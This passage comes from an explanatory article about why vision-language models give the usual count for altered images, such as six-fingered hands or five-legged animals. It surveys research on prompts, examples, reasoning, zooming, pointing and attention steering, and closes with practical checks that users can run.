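A model can't name the colour in a picture unless information about that colour is available somewhere in the network, so the 92.5% shows that it usually was. Size was harder to steer and needed changes to more layers, perhaps because it requires a comparison between two objects. The experiment didn't include counting, which requires the model to keep track of even more.

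Li and colleagues did include counts, among five kinds of question. For each picture, they told the model once to consider only the image and once to ignore it. The model got credit only if it preferred the right answer both times, so tossing a coin would score 25% and always following the same source would score zero. Six open models averaged 14.7%. The researchers then looked for a single direction *u* in the internal vector that controls the choice, and replaced the vector's component along it with a fixed value *c*:

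new vector = old vector − (component along *u*) × *u* + *c* × *u*

One value of *c* makes the model favour the picture, and another makes it favour general knowledge. Setting *c* this way raised the average score to 37.7% with no instruction in the prompt. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the improvement depended on the choice of direction.

Counting questions were among the hardest to improve. The models scored near zero on them at first. Li and colleagues then retrained the models on questions about places and times, which brought their score on colour questions close to 80%. Their score on counting questions also rose, but remained lower. If the models' only problem were giving the image too little weight, learning to follow the image should have helped with counts about as much as with colours. The difference suggests that the models also have trouble working out the number.

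A comparison with text suggests the same thing. When told to follow the altered fact, the unmodified models did so 73.9% of the time if it came as a sentence, such as "The horse has 5 legs", and 45.7% of the time if it came as a picture. They were about equally good at ignoring the sentence (69.5%) and the picture (68.9%). The sentence states the number five, whereas a model shown the picture has to count the legs. These percentages are averages over all five kinds of question, so the gap for counts alone could be larger or smaller.

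## Which changes remove the error

The steering experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that models give the picture too little weight and also have trouble working out the number. Ordinary remedies offer another test, because they act on different stages. In most current models, an instruction typed after the picture can't alter the visual tokens, so it can help only if the sixth finger is already in them. Zooming in does alter the tokens. The explanations therefore predict different results:

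| Change | Expectation outweighs the image | The detail is never resolved | The right number is misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to trust the picture | Gain | Little or no gain | Gain |
| Longer reasoning | Gain, if the model goes back to the picture | Little gain | Gain |
| Zooming in on the part | Little gain, unless it hides the subject | Gain | Little gain |
| Larger language model | Better or worse | Little gain with the same encoder | Unclear |
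| Training on counting | Gain | Gain only if the encoder also improves | Gain |

Contamination predicts that a wrong count of lines will come right once the user crops out the hand. Nobody appears to have tried this.

A change can also remove the error without making the model better at counting. Telling a model that a hand is unusual makes "six" more likely even if the model can't tell the fingers apart. A fair test therefore needs ordinary pictures as well as altered ones.

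### Telling the model to look again

Vo and colleagues tried two instructions on the five models of spring 2025. The first told the model not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible. The second asked the model to double-check its answer. Average accuracy on VLMBias rose from 17.05% to 18.92% with the first instruction and to 19.75% with the second. No model gained more than 4.3 points from either. The warning about altered images in *CounterCount* had a similarly small effect on newer models.

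These instructions should have helped more if the models had the right number available and were just in the habit of reporting another. But a model may be unable to change how much weight it gives the picture when instructed to. Li and colleagues found that models followed such instructions poorly and did much better when the researchers adjusted the internal vector directly. The failure of an instruction is therefore weaker evidence against the habit explanation than a success would have been for it.

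### Showing examples

Another approach is to put solved examples in the prompt. Vo and colleagues gave two models a picture of a normal four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, each labelled with the correct number of legs, before asking about a different animal. In a stronger version, the labels said that someone had verified the number. A third version added a hint that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs.

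| Altered animals | o4-mini, right | o4-mini, usual number | GPT-4.1, right | GPT-4.1, usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| Two examples | 1.84% | 80.51% | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| Two "verified" examples | 2.57% | 77.94% | 23.81% | 72.53% |
| "Verified" examples and hint | 8.30% | 13.04% | 60.81% | 30.40% |

The paper's main text concludes that examples don't help, but that is true only of o4-mini, which sometimes questioned whether the examples were valid. In the last row, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number when it had the hint, yet 79% of its answers were neither the usual number nor the right one. If the prior had been overriding a correct count, more of those answers should have been right.

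GPT-4.1's 61% is lower than the 75% a model would score by answering "five" to every hinted question without counting, since 68 of the 91 animals have five legs.

A larger experiment gives much better evidence that examples can help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models up to 32 solved examples. They balanced the examples so that each answer appeared about equally often, and mixed ordinary pictures with altered ones. These are the changes in leg-counting accuracy when Qwen3-VL models received 16 examples:

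| Qwen3-VL model | Altered animals | Ordinary animals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +11.0 points | −5.7 points |
| 8 billion | +8.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 billion | +32.6 | −7.0 |
| 235 billion | +29.4 | −6.3 |

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary animals is expected, because the examples teach the model that unusual numbers of legs are common. But a general tendency to avoid the usual number can't explain the results for the two largest models. If the 32-billion-parameter model had avoided the usual number regardless of the picture, it would have lost about as much accuracy on ordinary animals as it gained on altered ones, or more. It gained 33 points and lost 7, so its changes of answer must have depended on the picture. For many of these animals, the visual tokens evidently contained usable information about the number of legs.

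Wang and colleagues also blocked the visual tokens for the familiar subject, such as those that decoded to "peacock", while the model produced its answer. This required no examples. Accuracy on the counting questions rose by 14.2 points for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 40.9% to 58.8% for Gemma-4 31B. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less, which is good evidence that recognising the animal causes some of the errors.

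The remedy has limits that matter for hands. Examples helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. The researchers also tested 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar subject could interfere. They found no consistent gain, and accuracy fell for some numbers, including 10 and 15. They conclude that examples can bring out an ability the model already has but can't make a poor one reliable. Models will differ in whether they can count six fingers reliably.

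### Longer reasoning

On VLMBias, the accuracy of thinking models rose to about 40% as their reasoning got longer, then fell. The share of usual answers fell throughout. Vo and colleagues describe the later decline in accuracy as overthinking, but the models determined how long they reasoned, and they may have reasoned longest on the questions that were hardest for them. Reasoning time also varied by subject. In the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini spent an average of 17 seconds on chess pieces and 2 seconds on optical illusions, so comparing long answers with short ones partly compares different subjects.

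Turning reasoning on and off for the same pictures is a fairer test. *CounterCount* did this with a small and a large model from both the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. Reasoning raised average accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points when the questions were multiple-choice.

Chen and colleagues found larger gains when they ran the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL on *CDH-Bench*. The table shows multiple-choice answers to all 300 altered pictures, including those about colours and relations. The shares of usual answers are calculated from the published accuracy and collapse rates.

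| Qwen3-VL model | Instruct, right | Instruct, usual answer | Thinking, right | Thinking, usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 32% | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| 4 billion | 34% | 56% | 47% | 44% |
| 8 billion | 42% | 46% | 50% | 45% |
| 32 billion | 46% | 46% | 60% | 33% |

The Thinking versions did better at every size, by 8 to 16 points. The gains varied more on the yes/no questions, where the 2-billion-parameter model gained 18 points and the 32-billion-parameter model gained less than one. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning while answering may not account for the whole difference.

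synthsentience's *How AI Counts Things* (2026) tested xAI's Grok with reasoning off and on, using the same pictures of plain dots, which have no familiar subject. With reasoning off, Grok answered "25" for every picture that had between 24 and 31 dots. With reasoning on, its answers began to follow the true number, though they still favoured certain values and were usually slightly low.

Grok's written reasoning suggests why. For a picture of 26 dots, it divided the image into five regions, counted 4, 5, 6, 5 and 3 dots, and correctly added these to get 23. The experimenters think the three missing dots fell on the boundaries between regions. When they gave groups of dots distinct colours without moving them, Grok counted by colour and reached 26 in all five arrangements. This result fits the written steps well, though the steps don't prove how Grok reached its answer.

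So reasoning can replace an estimate with something closer to a count if the model divides the picture well. The bias towards 25 also shows that a model can be biased towards a number without recognising anything familiar, which is another reason to test for contamination with a neutral object.

Reasoning can also go wrong on simple pictures. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta and colleagues found that a thinking version of Qwen3 usually failed to give a readable number when a picture had more than ten objects, because it never stopped reasoning. The thinking version of Kimi-VL made larger errors than the ordinary version. These problems may not affect a question about six fingers, but they show that turning on reasoning does not reliably fix counting.

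### Why studies disagree about size

Larger models did better on *CDH-Bench*, while Vo and colleagues reported that larger open models had higher bias rates on VLMBias. *CounterCount* sides with the former, apart from the Gemma 3 family, and Mayer and colleagues found almost no effect of size on rare anatomy. Splitting the answers into three kinds makes the disagreement easier to understand:

| Model and test | Right | Usual answer | Other wrong answer |
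|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, VLMBias | 17% | 53% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, VLMBias | 14% | 68% | 18% |
| Pixtral 12B, VLMBias | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| Pixtral Large, VLMBias | 14% | 72% | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B Instruct, *CDH-Bench* | 32% | 50% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct, *CDH-Bench* | 46% | 46% | 8% |

In all three families, the larger model made far fewer "other" errors. On VLMBias, usual answers replaced them. On CDH-Bench, right answers increased because usual answers also fell, though by less. Larger models seem to have learned the usual number more reliably, which makes their errors more uniform.

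The higher bias rates therefore don't mean that larger models see worse. Their accuracy on VLMBias hardly changed, falling by 3 points in one family and rising by 1 in the other. On animal legs, accuracy could hardly fall, since the small Qwen2.5-VL scored only 0.18% and the large one zero. Improvements are easier to detect on *CDH-Bench*, because it offers the right answer as one of four options and includes colours, which models read more easily than counts.

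Size alone is a poor basis for choosing a model. In *CounterCount*, the open Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6% on altered pictures, higher than both closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

### Zooming and other tools

When Vo and colleagues enlarged whole pictures, average accuracy rose by only 2.85 points. Enlarging only the part being counted is a better test of resolution, because it gives that part more visual tokens.

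In the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini could write Python code to crop and zoom. Its accuracy on the largest images was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without tools. The model used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose with the time it spent using them. The paper attributes the low use to overconfidence.

The results for separate subjects suggest that reluctance to use tools isn't the whole problem. The model used tools on 40% of the leg questions but answered only 3.3% of all the leg questions correctly, so it was right on at most one in twelve of those where it used tools. A crop can make the legs larger, but the model still has to count them. It used tools most often on patterned grids, 47% of the time, and did slightly worse than without them. On game boards, accuracy rose from 5% to 14% with tools.

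Zooming seems more useful in recent models. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) compared zooming in on every item with zooming in only when the model's answers disagreed. Zooming in on every item was cheaper and worked better for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, while GPT-6.1 showed no clear difference. The paper cites earlier work on open models with 7 billion parameters, where zooming in on every item could make results worse.

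### Pointing at each item

Some models can output the coordinates of each item they count. Vo and colleagues tested three of these (Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B) on VLMBias. The three models averaged 36.02% accuracy, more than twice the 17.05% of the leading general models. The difference was much larger on animal legs, at 56.35% against 2.12%.

Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, got 74.36% of the leg questions right. The researchers used its counting function, which returns a list of points, and took the length of the list as the answer. The model never had to choose between the words "four" and "five", so an expectation about the word could not directly affect the count. This shows that a small model can locate an extra leg in these pictures, but not that Claude or GPT could do so with the encoders they have, because Moondream's training in pointing may have changed what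 its visual tokens contain.

The two Molmo models decide for themselves whether to point, and the wording of the question affected how often they did:

| Average of the two Molmo models | Pointed | Right |
|---|---|---|
| "How many legs does this animal have?" and similar | 38.87% | 29.49% |
| "Count the legs of this animal" and similar | 63.18% | 45.29% |

The pictures were the same, so the extra accuracy came from the new wording, most likely because it led to more pointing. If pointing explains the whole gain, about 65% of the answers that switched to pointing went from wrong to right. The five general models gained only 1.2 points from the same change in wording.

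Models without this training benefit much less. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, gave nine models a tool that draws a numbered tag wherever the model chooses and then returns the marked picture. Other tools let a model zoom in, grey out items it had counted, or add a grid. The tests used black dots and ordinary photographs, with no altered animals or hands, so they measure counting without a misleading expectation. These are six of the models' scores on 90 photographs with 2 to 10 objects:

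| Model (2026) | Number only | Step by step in words | With tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89% | 89% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66% | 76% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 77% | 68% |

Among these changes, only Qwen's gain from tags and Grok's gain from working step by step were clearly larger than chance would explain. Tags made several models less accurate at counting dots, with GPT-5 mini falling from 48% to 18%. Listing coordinates without seeing them drawn on the picture worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons.

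Inaccurate tag placement explains much of why tagging helped less than hoped. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically placed a tag within about 1 pixel of the object's centre on an 896-pixel image (0.16% of the image's shorter side), and Claude Sonnet 5 within about 30 pixels (3.4%). If a hand fills half the image's width and its fingers are 56 pixels wide, as in the earlier calculation for Gemma 3, a tag 30 pixels to one side of a finger's centre would fall just outside the finger.

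When a model points precisely, its tags seem to determine its answer. Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag after the model's first round of tagging. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged that object again in 84% of cases, and its final number matched the visible tags in 84% of cases.

Asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to check its tags did not help. It was right 39.9% of the time when a prompt asked whether it had missed anything and 45.5% of the time without that prompt. It tended to make a new estimate instead of inspecting the picture again.

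### Changing attention inside the model

Researchers can also make a model attend more to the relevant part of the image. In *CounterCount*, Qwen3-VL-8B attended 35% more to the altered part when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly, and Gemma-3-4B attended 20% more. The researchers then doubled or tripled the attention that selected heads gave to the altered part, and in some versions they also blocked the rest of the image. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 points across 14 open models.

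That figure is optimistic, because the researchers kept the best of 12 settings for each model and told the program where the altered part was. If the visual tokens already contained a count and the model only needed to attend to them more, this much help should have produced a larger gain. The small gain fits better with tokens that contain the shape of the extra part but not the count, which the model must still work out.

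In work first reported in November 2025, Sengupta and colleagues tested similar changes on images of plain shapes against patterned backgrounds. They doubled attention to the shapes and halved attention to the background in roughly the last third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers. Accuracy rose from 33% to 35% on the shapes and from 22% to 26% on a set of real photographs. The same change in the middle layers cut accuracy on the shapes to 10%, and forcing every layer to attend only to the image reduced it to zero. In Kimi-VL, none of the many versions of the change they tried raised accuracy on the shapes.

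Since these shapes have no usual number, the experiment can't show whether attention corrects a prior. It does show that more attention to the image isn't always better. The model must also attend to the question and to the results of its own earlier processing.

### A cure for one kind of picture

Training can correct a model's errors on a test without removing their cause. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, either by giving them the right answers to learn from or by rewarding them for answering correctly. It then tested them on VLMBias.

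| Right on altered animals | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 34.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

The training carried over from simple drawings to realistic pictures, so the models hadn't just memorised the test. But accuracy on the other VLMBias subjects rose by smaller and less consistent amounts, and the paper concludes that the benefit doesn't extend to other objects. The models learned to count legs, or at least to stop assuming four, but they didn't learn to check the number of parts in general.

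The pointing models also count some things poorly. Moondream scored 74% on legs but 55% on flags, 17% on logos, 2% on game boards and zero on patterned grids. Rows and columns are hard to mark with single points, so pointing may not work for everything people count.

A new model that answers "six" for a six-fingered hand may not be counting the fingers. Developers know about the error, and a model trained on many six-fingered hands could learn to answer "six" for any odd-looking hand. Ruling that out would require new pictures of hands with four, five, six and seven fingers. Testing the model on familiar objects that the developer had not trained it on, such as a fork with an extra prong, would then show whether the improvement was general.

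### Progress across model generations

The best models have become very good at counting plain objects. In October 2025, the best model in the study by Guo and colleagues gave the exact number for 60% of pictures with up to 20 shapes of one kind. A year later, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in all 50 pictures that Jia and colleagues used to compare models, some with 60 dots. GPT-5.5 was right on every trial that synthsentience reported. The newer tests use different pictures from the old one, but the improvement is too large for that to be the main reason.

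Progress varies by company and task. In June 2026, Understanding AI found gains in Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 but not in Google's Gemini models. Yet Gemini models did best in Jia's counting tests that autumn.

Familiar things that have been altered remain harder to count. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 74% of Jia's photographs with 2 to 10 objects, but for only 47.5% of the altered pictures in *CounterCount*, most of which had small counts. Reasoning was set to low in the first test and off in the second, which accounts for some of the gap. But the model was almost perfect on the ordinary pictures in *CounterCount*, also without reasoning. Better general counting has evidently not removed the bias toward the usual number, at least when a model answers without reasoning.

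### What a user can do now

Cropping the picture to the hand is worth trying first. If the hand fills a quarter of the image's width, cropping to it gives each finger about 16 times as many visual tokens in Gemma 3. Cropping should help less the more of the picture the hand already fills. The background-removal test in VLMBias supports cropping only weakly, because it often removed most of the subject too. For a question about lines beside a hand, cropping out the hand is a sensible precaution, though no experiment has tested it.

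The next step is to ask the model to count the fingertips from left to right and give the position of each one, without using finger names, because there are only five. The Molmo results support asking for both a count and points, but Jia's results suggest that most general models will gain little accuracy. The main benefit is that the user can compare each position with the picture and spot a missing or invented finger.

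The user should also compare the list with the final number, and look at the picture again if they differ. In Jia's tests, Claude Sonnet 5's answer matched the number of tags it had placed only 51% of the time. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that having code count the items on the model's own list can correct a wrong total, but the list isn't always more accurate than the answer. When the answer and the number of tags differed in Jia's tests, where models couldn't delete a misplaced tag, the answer was closer to the truth in 83% of cases.

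Repeating the question helps only if each attempt starts in a fresh session. In the AGI Friday trials, Claude Opus answered incorrectly only in a long chat that already contained wrong answers. Different answers across fresh sessions suggest that the count is unreliable, but identical answers are only weak evidence that it is right, because o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 mostly repeated the same wrong answers on VLMBias.

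Asking the model to rate its confidence does not help either. When Vo and colleagues asked those two models to do this, their ratings averaged 91%, but their accuracy was 18%. A better check is to ask the same question about an ordinary hand in another fresh session. If the model answers "six" there too, its "six" for the unusual hand is not evidence that it counted the fingers.
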